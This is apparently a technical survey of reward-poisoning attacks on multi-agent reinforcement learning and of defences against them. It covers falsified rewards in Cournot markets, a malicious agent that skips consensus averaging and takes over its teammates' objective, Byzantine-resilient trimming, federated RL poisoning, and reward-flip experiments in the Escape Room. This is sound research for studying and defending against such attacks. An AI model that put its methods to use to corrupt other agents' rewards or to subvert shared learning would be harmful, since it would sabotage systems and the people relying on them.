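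At that point the altered firm's reported profit equals its true profit of 6.28, so comparing the two would reveal no tampering. Each of the other nine firms earns 14.92, more than before. Total profit rises from 133.9 to 140.5 because the firms had been producing more than the amount that maximizes their joint profit, and they now produce slightly less in total. With $\delta = -10$, the altered firm expands to 34.55 units and total profit falls to 120.3. The altered firm then earns 25.12, almost twice its original profit, because its rivals cut their output. Falsifying an agent's reward can therefore benefit that agent at the expense of agents whose rewards were unchanged.

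### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 has two parts. The first is a minimum distance between the old equilibrium $x^*$ and the new one $\tilde x^*$:

$$\lVert \tilde x^* - x^* \rVert \ge \frac{\beta\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\rho(H)}.$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of how each agent's slope changes with each agent's choice, and $\rho(H)$ is the largest factor by which $H$ can stretch a vector at any point between the two equilibria. The second part limits the corruption budget. The expected total of the corrections over $T$ rounds is at most a constant times $T^{1 - 2\alpha/3}$. This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average correction per round falls towards zero.

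The first part follows from comparing the equations for the two equilibria. At the original equilibrium, every agent's choice equals its best response. At the new one, the same holds for every agent except $k$, whose choice falls short of its true best response by $\delta$. The joint choice must therefore move far enough to create this gap. Strong monotonicity and $\rho(H)$ together limit how fast the gap can grow as the joint choice moves, which gives the minimum distance.

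The second part requires the falsified game to be strongly monotone, so that learners still converge in it. Yao and colleagues show that this holds whenever $\lVert\delta\rVert < \beta/L$, where $L$ measures how much the curvature of agent $k$'s payoff varies with everyone's choices. Play then approaches $\tilde x^*$, and the correction shrinks with the remaining distance. The exponent is $2\alpha/3$ rather than $\alpha$ because convergence holds only on average, so the proof must allow for occasional rounds far from equilibrium that may need large corrections.

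A Cournot payoff has constant curvature, so $L$ is zero and any shift is allowed. In prize contests, which are harder to attack, adding agents shrinks the largest permitted shift in proportion to $1/n$ and the guaranteed displacement in proportion to $n^{-5/2}$.

These minimum distances can be far below the actual displacement. In the ten-firm market, the formula guarantees a displacement of at least 0.45 units, or 0.91 with the larger value of $\beta$ that Yao and colleagues use, but the firms' outputs actually move by a combined distance of 9.5. This gap also affects the paper's comparison between attacking one agent and attacking all of them. Yao and colleagues describe a large gain in distance from attacking everyone, but solving the market exactly gives a displacement of at most 2 times the size of the combined shift when the attacker can reach all ten firms, against 1.9 times when it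 can reach only one. Reaching every firm mainly adds control over direction, since the attacker can then move the equilibrium any way it likes.

### The simulations

Yao and colleagues ran the attack on markets of 10, 50 and 100 firms, with $\delta = 10$ and 20 independent runs for each market size. The distance from the original equilibrium kept falling without an attack but levelled off under attack, as expected if the firms were converging to a different point. The displacement was smaller in larger markets, and the total correction grew more slowly over time.

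The first of these trends is harder to interpret because the shift is so large. With $\delta = 10$, the formula gives the altered firm a negative output in all three markets. The rules forbid negative output, so the firm's equilibrium output is zero. A firm can fall by 16.4 units before it reaches zero in the ten-firm market, but by only 1.8 in the hundred-firm market. This floor alone would make the displacement shrink as the market grows. Without it, the exact displacement is close to $2\delta$ in a market of any size. Yao and colleagues report the same decline in runs with $\delta = -10$, where the floor does not apply and the exact displacements are 19.0, 19.8 and 19.9. Those runs may have stopped before learning had finished.

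The floor also weakens the result on cumulative corrections. A firm stuck at zero output never reaches the peak of its false payoff curve, so the correction doesn't vanish. For ten firms it settles at about 1 per round, so the total eventually grows in proportion to time. That growth is too small to see when cumulative corrections are in the hundreds of thousands. The example with $\delta = 5$ avoids the problem because the altered firm keeps producing.

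The runs with $\delta = -10$ confirmed that total profit falls, and markets where firms had different costs gave similar results. The attack also moved the equilibrium with MAMD, an older and slower algorithm, but the displacement had no clear relationship to market size.

### Faster learners are cheaper to mislead

The exponent $1 - 2\alpha/3$ falls as $\alpha$ rises, so a group that learns faster can be misled with less total corruption. Yao and colleagues also prove that agents using MD-SCB still converge to the original equilibrium if the total corruption grows more slowly than $T^{1-\alpha}$, however the attacker uses it. The table compares the two bounds at the three learning speeds in the simulations. Its last column leaves out constant factors, so only the ratios between its entries are meaningful.

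| Learning speed α | MD-SCB still converges if corruption grows more slowly than | Budget with which the attack succeeds | That budget at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $T^{0.75}$ | $T^{0.83}$ | 100,000 |
| 0.15 | $T^{0.85}$ | $T^{0.90}$ | 251,000 |
| 0.05 | $T^{0.95}$ | $T^{0.97}$ | 631,000 |

Nobody knows whether a better attack would succeed in the gap between the two bounds or a better algorithm would prevent it. In the simulations, the fastest learners did need the smallest total correction.

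Small probes make the learner easier to manipulate because dividing the payoff by the probe size $A$ also divides any falsification by $A$, which magnifies it. Ordinary noise averages out over many probes, but the attacker's correction depends on the action the agent has just tried, so it consistently biases the estimated slope in one direction. MD-SCB shrinks its probes roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$. After 10,000 rounds, they are a tenth of their original size at $\alpha = 0.25$ and still almost two-thirds at $\alpha = 0.05$. The slower learner, with $\alpha = 0.05$, is therefore harder to manipulate, but its large probes keep its play away from the equilibrium for longer.

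This suggests making the learning rate decay faster as a defence. If the designer knows that total corruption grows no faster than $T^{\rho}$, with $\rho$ below 1, Yao and colleagues give a schedule that brings the squared error down as $T^{-2(1-\rho)/3}$. However, this can make learning extremely slow. Without corruption, MD-SCB at its best needs 100 times as many rounds to cut the squared error tenfold. With $\rho = 0.9$, the protected version needs $10^{15}$ times as many rounds for the same reduction. The designer also has to estimate the attacker's budget in advance.

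An attacker who only wants to delay the group needs less corruption. It can falsify rewards at first and then stop, leaving the agents to recover. MD-SCB is guaranteed to keep its full speed only if corruption grows more slowly than $T^{1-3\alpha}$, which is $T^{0.25}$ for the fastest version.

### From firms to teams

Cooperative teams can fall within the theorem's scope. If all agents share one payoff and that payoff has a single, sufficiently curved peak, the game is strongly monotone and its only equilibrium is the team's best outcome. Suppose two robots carry a beam at speeds $x$ and $y$ and share the payoff

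$$U = 10 - (x-y)^2 - (x-5)^2 - (y-5)^2.$$

They do best at speed 5, where each receives 10. An attacker shifts the first robot's payoff by $\delta = 1.5$. If the second robot is frozen at speed 5, the first slows to 3.5 and the team payoff falls to 5.5. If the second robot can learn, it slows down to stay closer to its partner, which makes the first robot slow down more. The first robot ends at speed 3 and the second at speed 4, with a team payoff of 4.

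Here the teammate makes the damage worse by learning to accommodate the shifted robot, which can move the pair further from the optimum. The minimax result for flipped rewards doesn't apply because the shifted robot isn't trying to minimize the team payoff.

Flipping one robot's reward in this team turns the single peak of its payoff into a minimum, so that robot does best at one end of its range. If speeds can vary from 0 to 10, no pure equilibrium remains. At the mixed equilibrium, the first robot picks 0 or 10 with equal probability, the second stays at 5, and the team payoff is −40. The theorem doesn't guarantee that learners will reach this equilibrium, because it requires the falsified game to be strongly monotone and this one isn't.

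A flip changes each reward by twice its size, so the total corruption grows in proportion to time unless the agent's rewards approach zero. In the beam game at the flipped equilibrium, the attacker has to turn −40 into +40 in every round. This takes far more total corruption than the shift, but that may not matter to an attacker who controls the reward channel. The slower learning schedules offer no guarantee against a flip, because their guarantees require total corruption to grow more slowly than time.

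The route by which the change spreads carries over, as does the finding that a small, fading alteration to one agent can permanently displace a cooperative optimum. The theorem doesn't cover teams with several equilibria. It also doesn't generally cover agents that learn neural-network policies, because their returns rarely have a single peak as the network's weights vary.

### Limits on attacks that touch only rewards

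Yao and colleagues' attacker succeeds if the group ends up anywhere other than its original equilibrium. Forcing a particular outcome is harder. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) study an attacker who can change every agent's rewards but must keep their averages within the original range of 0 to 1. The attacker wants the agents to follow a chosen policy almost always, while the total size of the reward changes grows more slowly than time. Liu and Lai prove that for some games and target policies, an attacker who changes only rewards, based on the current state and actions, cannot achieve this.

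Their counterexample is a cooperative game. Two agents always receive equal rewards, each episode has two steps, and the attacker wants both agents to defect throughout. Mutual defection pays 0.2 at the first step and leads, nine times out of ten, to a state where mutual defection pays only 0.1. Any other joint action leads, nine times out of ten, to a state where mutual defection pays 0.9. An agent that follows the target policy therefore expects

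$$0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.38$$

over the episode. An agent that cooperates once, at the first step, can expect 0.82 from the second step alone, even if the attacker cuts its first reward to zero. To make defection attractive, the attacker has to keep changing the rewards for defection itself. It then pays in every episode, including those in which the agents do what it wants. Since the attacker fails with access to both agents' rewards, it would also fail with access to one.

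The protection comes from the consequences of actions, which the attacker can't change. It applies only to this target and only against attacks that use little manipulation. In simulations of 10 million episodes, the total manipulation in Liu and Lai's reward attack on this target grew in proportion to time. The attack needed little manipulation when the target was instead to cooperate in the first state and the low-reward state, and to defect only in the high-reward state. An attacker who can also override actions needs little manipulation to force any target policy that gives every agent some positive reward at each step.

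The restriction on the range is essential. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) find the same divide for a single learner in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. With bounded rewards, changing rewards alone can't install some policies. Without the bound, it can install any policy in an efficient learner, with a total amount of tampering of roughly $\sqrt{T}$. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a literal flip breaks the bound by moving them to between −1 and 0. The impossibility result then doesn't apply, but a simple check on the range of rewards would detect the flip. If rewards already run from −1 to 1, the flipped rewards stay within the range and the check would miss them.

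Attackers can also tamper with recorded data before anyone learns from it. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who edits all agents' rewards in a fixed dataset so that each agent's target action is best whatever the others do. A linear program finds the smallest such edit. The dataset must cover every joint action in every state, because otherwise the attack isn't guaranteed to work on every learner.

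In the worst case, the total change an attacker must make to the rewards grows exponentially with the number of agents. Wu and colleagues construct a dataset in which the target action always earns the lowest possible reward and every alternative the highest, so the attacker has to reverse nearly all the rewards. Much of this growth comes from the size of the dataset, which must cover every joint action. With two actions each, two agents have 4 joint actions and ten agents have 1,024. The method could still be useful to an attacker with access to only one agent. In a single-stage game, the conditions that make an agent's action dominant involve only that agent's rewards, so the attacker could control that agent's choice and leave the others to adapt to it.

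Installing a Nash equilibrium requires weaker conditions than making every target action dominant. In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) show how to install one in two-player zero-sum games without full data coverage. Their conditions compare the target only with outcomes in which one player deviates, so if each player has ten actions, they involve 19 of the 100 joint actions. However, the attack keeps the game zero-sum, so every edit changes both players' rewards.

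*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a small amount of reward tampering can control a single learner, in environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of known features. The test looks for a false reward function of the same linear form that leaves the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged and makes each of those actions better than its alternatives by some margin $\epsilon$. If the largest achievable margin is positive, an attacker can make the learner adopt the target policy with total tampering that grows more slowly than time. If it is zero or negative, no such attack works against every learner, and even a standard algorithm with no special defences can resist. The largest achievable margin in Rangi and colleagues' counterexample is −0.1.

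Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on learned linear approximations of three control tasks: a car climbing a hill, a running robot and a pendulum. They collected 100 versions that the test rated vulnerable and 100 that it rated robust, and ran each for up to 20,000 episodes. The victim learned the attacker's policy in 97 to 100% of the vulnerable versions, depending on the task. The attacker failed to install its policy in 88 to 93% of the robust versions. Different approximations of the same task could receive different ratings, so a rating applies to the representation the agent learns from and may not hold for the underlying task.

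If an altered agent's teammates are frozen and the linear description fits, the test could also show whether an attacker can easily install the policy that minimises the team return. It doesn't cover teammates that are still learning, because they change the transition probabilities, which must stay fixed for the test to apply.

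## How an altered reward spreads when agents share what they learn

In the markets that Yao and colleagues studied, the altered firm influenced its rivals only through its output. Agents in many cooperative teams also share what they learn, so a false reward given to one agent can directly affect its teammates' estimates. How far the effect spreads depends mostly on whether the altered agent also uses its teammates' estimates or only sends its own.

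### Learning a team reward that no agent can see

In decentralised actor-critic learning, $N$ agents try to maximise their average return without a central computer. Each agent sees the state and everyone's actions, but only its own private reward $r^i$. It therefore has to estimate the team-average reward. It keeps weights $\lambda^i$ that predict this reward from a list of features $f(s,a)$, weights $v^i$ that predict the return from each state, written $V(s; v^i)$, from features $\phi(s)$, and parameters $\theta^i$ for its policy. At each time step, every agent does the following:

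1. It acts, then observes the new state $s'$ and its private reward.
2. It corrects both predictions using that private reward, with step size $\eta$:

$$\tilde\lambda^i = \lambda^i + \eta\,\big(r^i - f^\top\lambda^i\big)\,f, \qquad \tilde v^i = v^i + \eta\,\big(r^i + \gamma V(s';v^i) - V(s;v^i)\big)\,\phi.$$

3. It updates its policy, making the action it just took more likely if the estimated team reward plus the value of the new state exceeds the value of the old one. The size of the change is proportional to $f^\top\lambda^i + \gamma V(s';v^i) - V(s;v^i)$.
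4. It sends $\tilde\lambda^i$ and $\tilde v^i$ to its neighbours and replaces its own weights with a weighted average of what it holds and what it receives, $\lambda^i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\tilde\lambda^j$, and likewise for $v^i$. This is the consensus step.

Step 2 pulls each agent's estimate towards its own reward, and step 4 balances these pulls against each other. The pulls count equally if, for every agent, the weights it gives out sum to 1 and the weights it receives from the whole network sum to 1. All the estimates then settle on the team average.

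Step 3 does not use the private reward. An agent's policy follows the estimated team reward, so flipping its private reward affects its behaviour only through that estimate.

### One agent skips the consensus step

*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies a malicious agent that learns from a reward it chooses and skips the averaging in step 4. The agent still sends its estimates to its neighbours, which average them in as usual.

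Their first theorem holds the policies fixed. With agent 1 as the adversary, every agent's reward weights converge with probability one to the same $\lambda$, the solution of

$$F^\top D\,(R^1 - F\lambda) = 0.$$

Here $R^1$ lists agent 1's reward for every state and joint action, $F$ lists the features, and $D$ weights each such pair by how often it occurs. The solution is the best linear fit to agent 1's reward. The other agents' rewards do not appear in the equation, although those agents keep learning from their own rewards. The value weights also converge to an estimate of agent 1's return. A second theorem shows that the policies then converge to a local optimum of agent 1's objective, up to the error in the linear estimates.

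The proof assumes exactly one adversary, which sends the same numbers to all its neighbours. It also assumes that the agents use the same features, that the network is connected on average and that the step sizes shrink to zero. The adversary, agent 1, ignores the other agents' estimates, so its own converge as they would if it were learning alone. Averaging then removes all disagreement within the network, and the other agents' estimates converge to agent 1's.

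A one-number version shows why the teammates' own rewards lose out. Suppose five fully connected agents estimate the average reward for a single action, and each gives every estimate a weight of 1/5. Agent 1 skips the averaging and settles on its own reward $\tilde r_1$. The other four settle on a common value $m$:

$$m = \frac{\tilde r_1 + 4\eta\,\bar r}{1 + 4\eta},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of their four rewards. At every step, averaging pulls them a fixed fraction of the way towards agent 1, while their own rewards pull them back with a strength proportional to $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, agent 1's reward already has 96% of the weight. As $\eta$ shrinks to zero, which learners need in order to converge, its share rises to 100%.

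Figura and colleagues tested the attack on five agents in a 6 by 6 grid. Each agent had its own target cell and was penalized for its distance from the target and for collisions. They trained the agents for 200 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, using neural networks in place of the linear estimates. All five agents reached their targets when there was no adversary, but when one agent was an adversary, it was the only one to reach its target.

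The adversary in this experiment kept its ordinary reward and only stopped averaging. Its reward depended on the other agents only through collisions, so once those agents adopted it as the team's objective, they had almost no incentive to go to any particular place.

### What the flip adds

We can separate the effect of flipping one agent's reward from the effect of skipping the consensus step by working out what five agents end up optimising in each case. The table assumes equal averaging weights, small step sizes and accurate estimates.

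| Rewards | Agent 1 averages as normal | Agent 1 skips the averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Private, none altered | $(r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4+r_5)/5$ | $r_1$ |
| Private, agent 1 flipped | $(r_2+r_3+r_4+r_5-r_1)/5$ | $-r_1$ |
| Shared reward $r$, none altered | $r$ | $r$ |
| Shared reward $r$, agent 1's copy flipped | $3r/5$ | $-r$ |

If agent 1 still averages, the flip has a limited effect. Let $J$ be the true average return and $J_1$ agent 1's true return. The group now maximises $J - \tfrac25 J_1$. If $\pi^*$ is the best joint policy for the true objective and $\tilde\pi$ the best for the distorted one, then

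$$J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; \tfrac25\,\big(J_1(\pi^*) - J_1(\tilde\pi)\big).$$

So the average return falls by at most two-fifths of agent 1's own loss, or at most $2/N$ of that loss in a team of $N$ agents. In the grid, the four teammates would still head for their targets while agent 1 went to the cell farthest from its own. If agent 1 also skipped the averaging, its teammates would neglect their targets and could gain only by colliding with agent 1.

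Flipping one agent's copy of a shared reward does not by itself change which policy is best, because the five-agent average, $3r/5$, ranks all policies the same way as $r$. Even the altered agent keeps cooperating, since its policy follows the averaged estimate. In the button game, by contrast, flipping one player's copy of a shared payoff set that player against its partner. Averaging protects the team this way only when there are at least three agents, because with two, the true and flipped rewards cancel and leave nothing to learn from. An attacker could also make a larger change than a flip. Replacing $r$ with $-5r$ for one agent in five makes the average $-r/5$, which reverses the objective, though a check on the range of rewards would catch it.

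Skipping the averaging is also harmless with a shared reward, as long as nobody alters that reward. All five agents minimise the team return only when one agent both skips the averaging and learns from an altered reward. An outside attacker who rewrites one agent's rewards leaves its program intact, so that agent still averages. A malicious participant can make both changes, which makes it far more dangerous here.

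There are also cases in between. If agent 1 keeps a share $k$ of its own estimate at each consensus step and divides the rest equally among its teammates' estimates, its reward has a weight of

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{6 - 5k}$$

in what the group optimises. Normal averaging has $k = 0.2$, which gives 1/5. At $k = 0.8$ the weight is 1/2, and a flipped copy of a shared reward exactly cancels the other four. Above that, the whole team works against its own reward. At $k = 0.96$, agent 1 has 83% of the weight even though it never quite stops averaging.

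### Discarding extreme values

The usual defence is for each agent to ignore its most extreme neighbours. In a trimmed mean, an agent sorts the values it receives for each weight, drops the $H$ largest and the $H$ smallest, and averages the rest. $H$ is the number of bad agents the designer expects.

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows that trimming each weight separately can fail even in a tiny problem. Three honest agents estimate an average reward in two states while a fourth agent keeps sending the same false pair of weights. Despite the trimming, the honest agents' estimate for one state ends up higher than the reward any of them receives there. An attacker can bias each weight within the range that survives trimming, and the errors add up in the prediction.

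Their alternative uses the fact that an honest update can only move a neighbour's weights along the current feature vector $f$ (step 2 above). The receiving agent projects the difference between its neighbour's new weights and its own onto $f$:

$$\epsilon^{ij} = \frac{f^\top(\tilde\lambda^j - \lambda^i)}{\eta\,\lVert f\rVert^2}.$$

If the two agents agreed beforehand, this number equals the neighbour's prediction error. The agent then trims and averages these numbers and applies the result to its own weights. However many weights the attacker sends, it can influence only one number per prediction at each step.

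The convergence proof allows for up to $H$ Byzantine agents, which can send anything to anyone and act however they like. The network must be $(2H+1)$-robust, meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $2H+1$ or more neighbours outside it. Even a fully connected team needs at least $4H+1$ agents for this, so tolerating one Byzantine agent takes a team of at least five. The Byzantine agents' policies must also eventually converge.

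Under these conditions, the honest agents' policies converge near a local optimum of their own average return. How near depends on how much their rewards differ. If all the honest agents receive the same reward, their estimates converge to the correct values, and false messages do no lasting damage. If their rewards differ, trimming can discard an honest agent's value. For example, if an action is worth 10 to one agent and nothing to the other four, the true average is 2, but with $H = 1$ those four each discard the 10.

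Figura and colleagues tested a neural-network version in the same kind of grid, with five agents, 10,000 episodes of 20 steps and five random seeds. One of their adversaries comes close to a flip of the team reward. It trained the estimates it sent on the negative of the other agents' average reward, ignored what they sent, and used a separate private value estimate to pursue its own target. It drove its teammates to minimise their own returns when they did not trim, but they learned near-optimal policies when they trimmed with $H = 1$. Trimming also worked against an adversary that sent its ordinary estimates without averaging and against one that sent constant values.

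This defence protects only what the teammates learn from messages. The adversary still acts in the shared environment, and the honest agents optimise their return given whatever it does. In the grid, its movements could do little harm because its objective was mainly to reach its own target. An adversary that physically blocked its teammates would still be a problem even if they discarded all its messages.

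### Exact recovery from corrupted messages

Trimming also introduces its own error, which *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) traces to one-sided communication. Each agent decides separately which values to drop, so one agent may use a neighbour's estimate while the neighbour discards that agent's estimate. Some agents then have more influence than others, and the group no longer converges to an even average. This imbalance is a milder form of the one that lets an agent take over by skipping the consensus step.

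Their remedy is to have every agent pass on the messages it receives, so that each agent gets several copies of a teammate's estimate by different routes. It accepts the estimate only if enough copies match. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends this from Q-learning to the actor-critic algorithm above. If an attacker can corrupt at most $F$ transmissions per time step, and agents that use each other's estimates share at least $r > 2F$ routes, then requiring $r - F$ matching copies removes every false message. The learned estimates then converge exactly to the values they would have reached without an attack.

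They tested this on ten simulated robots learning to form a circle, with one or two corrupted transmissions per time step. Their method matched the reward of a team that was not under attack. Trimmed means and the projection method both ended with visibly lower reward, even though the network met the robustness condition for the projection method. A team that converges "near" the right answer can therefore still lose some performance.

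The exact guarantee covers a narrower threat, in which every agent follows the protocol and only messages in transit are corrupted. Lee and Panagou cite a proof that exact recovery is generally impossible when the agents themselves are Byzantine. Matching copies show that a message arrived unaltered, but not that its sender learned from the true reward. An agent with a flipped reward sends the same estimate by every route, so it passes the check. If it averages normally, the group converges exactly to the distorted average in the table. If it skips the averaging, the check doesn't stop it from taking over the group's estimate.

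### Federated learning

In federated reinforcement learning, each agent usually practises the same task in its own copy of the environment, without interacting with the others, and sends its updated policy to a central server. The server averages the policies and sends the result back as every agent's starting point for the next round. An altered reward can therefore affect the other agents only through this shared policy.

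The protocol makes it harder for an agent to ignore the others, because the server replaces each agent's policy with its average every round. Ma, Etesami and Rathi, in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker that accepts the shared policy and poisons the rewards one agent uses to update it. At each local training step, the attacker shifts that agent's sequence of rewards by a total distance $\epsilon$, in the direction that lowers the agent's training objective fastest. If the agents also share value estimates, the attacker trains a private one on the true rewards, to work out which changes will do the most harm, and a public one on the false rewards, which it sends to the server.

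There is a proof that poisoning a single round can lower the shared policy's performance if the budget $\epsilon$ is below a threshold and the poisoned agent's update affects the shared objective in the right direction. With $n$ agents, the threshold is proportional to $1/n$, and the largest drop the proof gives is proportional to $1/n^2$.

Experiments on standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, showed a similar dilution. With $\epsilon = 1$, one poisoned agent could damage a system of at most three or four agents, depending on the task. With $\epsilon = 100$, it could damage a system of 100 agents. Poisoning one in every four agents also damaged systems of all sizes up to 100.

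Ma and colleagues didn't test a plain flip, but we can compare its size with their budgets. They measure the distance between true and false rewards as the square root of the summed squared changes. The reward in the pole-balancing task is 1 per step, so flipping it throughout a 300-step episode gives a distance of $2\sqrt{300}$, or about 35, which is far above the small budget and well within the large one. A flip of that size may do less damage than their attack, whose changes are chosen for maximum effect.

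In one defence, the server ran each submitted policy for ten episodes and weighted it by its average reward. This reduced the damage in three simpler tasks but failed in HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The weighting formula may be partly responsible. It divides each policy's reward by the sum of all the rewards, which gives the worse policy more weight when both rewards are negative. For example, policies that score −100 and −300 get weights of 0.25 and 0.75. HalfCheetah policies can score below zero early in training. The test also used only two agents, one of them poisoned, which is the hardest case for any defence based on averaging.

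Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, consider reward manipulation often impractical and instead let malicious agents write their policy updates directly. Ma and colleagues consider reward poisoning realistic, since an attacker could buy a device that takes part in the system and feed its sensors false signals. The disagreement is about what the attacker controls. An attacker who can only reach a device's sensors may have no option but to falsify its rewards, which is unnecessary for one who can rewrite its software.

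The direct attack turns the server's averaged update as far as possible from its original direction. It defeated several robust averaging rules, including one designed for federated reinforcement learning that had withstood earlier attacks. In response, Fang and colleagues split the agents into separate groups that each train a policy. After training, the policies vote on every action, or the system takes a kind of median if actions are continuous. Each agent belongs to one group, so it can corrupt only one vote, whether it sends a false update or learns from a flipped reward. In tests on three control tasks, the voting system under attack got close to the reward that ordinary averaging got without an attack.

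Voting works because every policy in a federated system does the same job. If the agents in a team have different roles, the other agents' policies may not be able to replace the one the attacker corrupted.

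## Experiments in which the teammates keep learning

*PIMbot* explicitly tests a reward flip in small groups of simulated robots with different roles. It first appeared in 2023, and an extended version followed in May 2026. In both versions, one robot learns from a reversed reward while its teammates keep learning from their own. The group fails when it needs every robot, but otherwise succeeds. However, a robot that does nothing has the same effect, so these failures are weak evidence that reversing a robot's reward does more harm than losing the robot.

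### The Escape Room and agents that pay each other

Most of the tests use the Escape Room, a game that Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. In ER(N, M), N agents start in a room with a lever and a door. The door opens only if at least M of them pull the lever. An agent receives a reward of 10 for going through the open door, −1 for pulling the lever or making a wasted move, and 0 for staying put. The episode ends when an agent leaves or after five steps.

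Each agent would like somebody else to pull the lever. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary learners never solve the game, because they either stay at the start or rush to a closed door. Their remedy, called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), lets agents pay each other. Each agent has a policy and a separate network that decides how much to pay every other agent for its latest action, up to a limit of 2 in this game. Agent $j$ then learns from

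$$r_j = r_j^{\text{env}} + \sum_{i \ne j} p_{i \to j},$$

where $r_j^{\text{env}}$ is its reward from the game and $p_{i\to j}$ is the payment from agent $i$. Learning proceeds in a loop:

1. The agents play an episode and pay each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase its total reward, including payments.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payments to increase its own game reward in that second episode, minus a charge for what it paid out in the first.

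In the last step, an agent learns to reward other agents for actions that help it. In 20 runs each of ER(2,1) and ER(3,2), the agents divided the work and came close to the best possible totals of 9 and 8, respectively.

*PIMbot* also uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the hand-worked example. Each agent sees what both agents did in the previous round. The 2026 version adds a stag hunt, again with payoffs of 5 for a stag and 1 for a hare, but for groups of two, three or four agents. All the agents in a group must hunt the stag to catch it. The results come from 10 runs of each environment.

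### The plain flip

An ordinary LIO agent follows the gradient that increases its expected return. The altered agent, which the 2026 version of *PIMbot* labels "Reverse Policy (Reward-Flip)", follows the same gradient in the opposite direction. This is equivalent to negating every reward it receives, including those from teammates.

With one such agent, the success rate fell to zero in ER(2,1) and ER(4,3), but the group still solved ER(4,2) because it had a spare agent. The task takes M agents at the lever and one at the door, which leaves N − M − 1 to spare. That is one agent in ER(4,2) and none in the other two.

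The agents learn with the flipped reward in place. Neither version describes a period in which the group learned to cooperate before one member's reward was reversed. A success rate of zero therefore means that the group didn't learn to cooperate with the altered agent present, not that it left an equilibrium it had already reached.

### Whether the agent reversed its own reward or the team's

Both versions of *PIMbot* are inconsistent about which reward the agent reverses. The 2023 version introduces an agent that "aims to minimize its own rewards", and the equations in both versions negate the agent's own return. But in discussing the results, both versions describe the same agent as minimising the collective reward. The equations are more reliable, because an LIO agent maximises its own return, and switching from gradient ascent to gradient descent makes it minimise that same return.

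This could matter a great deal because pulling the lever carries a penalty. If the agent's own reward is literally flipped, it gains 1 by pulling the lever, so it might choose to pull it when all the other agents avoid doing so.

Under Yang and colleagues' rules, this probably doesn't rescue the team, because the flipped agent also earns 1 for any other wasted move. If it pulls the lever while a teammate waits at the door, the teammate leaves and the episode ends, so the agent has earned only 1. If it walks back and forth between the start and the closed door, it can earn 1 in each of the five steps. Pulling the lever therefore loses it reward on every step except the fifth, when no further moves remain.

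Payments remove even that opportunity. The table shows how much a single pull is worth to each kind of agent, with and without the largest payment LIO allows in this game.

| | No payment | Payment of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | −1 | +1 |
| Agent with its own reward flipped | +1 | −1 |

The payment that persuades an ordinary agent to pull the lever drives a flipped agent away from it.

An agent trained on the reversed collective reward would behave much the same way in ER(2,1). It would stay off the lever whenever a teammate could use the door, refuse to leave through an open door and waste as many moves as it could. The failure in that game therefore doesn't show which of the two objectives the experimenters used.

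### How payments carry the effect to teammates

According to the 2023 version, the flip makes the altered agent lower its own reward from the game and behave in ways that lead its teammates to give it smaller and smaller incentives. LIO's learning rule explains why the incentives shrink. The rule keeps an agent giving incentives only if they lead to episodes in which that agent earns more reward. Without such episodes, only the penalty for giving incentives remains, and it pushes them towards zero.

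In ER(2,1) and ER(4,3), the teammates then have no reason to move either. The loyal agent in ER(2,1) could pull the lever, but it would lose 1 and gain nothing, since the flipped agent loses 10 by leaving. The three loyal agents in ER(4,3) can hold the lever down but have nobody to send through the door, so they also do best by staying at the start. In ER(4,2), the three loyal agents can still open the door and leave, so it remains worthwhile for them to reward each other.

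The iterated prisoner's dilemma shows more exactly how payments can backfire. Suppose an agent's partner pays it $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting. Yang and colleagues show that each update changes an ordinary agent's probability of cooperating by

$$k\,(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1),$$

where $k$ is a positive constant and the 1 is what the agent gains by defecting. A flip puts a minus sign in front. Without payments, the flipped agent therefore moves towards cooperation, as it did in the single-round game. Once its partner pays over 1 more for cooperation than for defection, it moves towards defection.

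An LIO agent calculates how a payment will change the recipient's next policy, so the partner's response depends on what that calculation assumes about the flipped agent. If it assumes an ordinary learner, the partner will raise $\eta_C$ towards the limit of 3 that Yang and colleagues set for this game, which pushes the flipped agent further towards defection. If it includes the reversed sign, the partner will learn to pay for defection, which makes the flipped agent cooperate. *PIMbot* doesn't specify which model the teammates had, and the results it describes for the plain flip all come from the Escape Room.

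Both versions of *PIMbot* also describe teammates that send negative payments to coax an inactive agent into moving, but payments can't fall below zero in Yang and colleagues' Escape Room. The *PIMbot* experimenters may have changed the payment network or plotted payments net of their cost, but they don't explain the difference.

### An idle agent does the same damage

In *PIMbot*'s "Bypass Policy", one agent stays at the start and never acts. The table compares those results with the plain flip, which helps to separate the effects of hostility from those of absence. The last two columns are calculated from Yang and colleagues' rules, assuming that several agents can leave together.

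| Game | Agents needed | Success with one idle | Success with one flipped | Best total, everyone helping | Best total, one idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER(2,1) | 2 of 2 | zero | zero | 9 | 0 |
| ER(4,3) | 4 of 4 | zero | zero | 7 | 0 |
| ER(4,2) | 3 of 4 | still solved | still solved | 18 | 8 |

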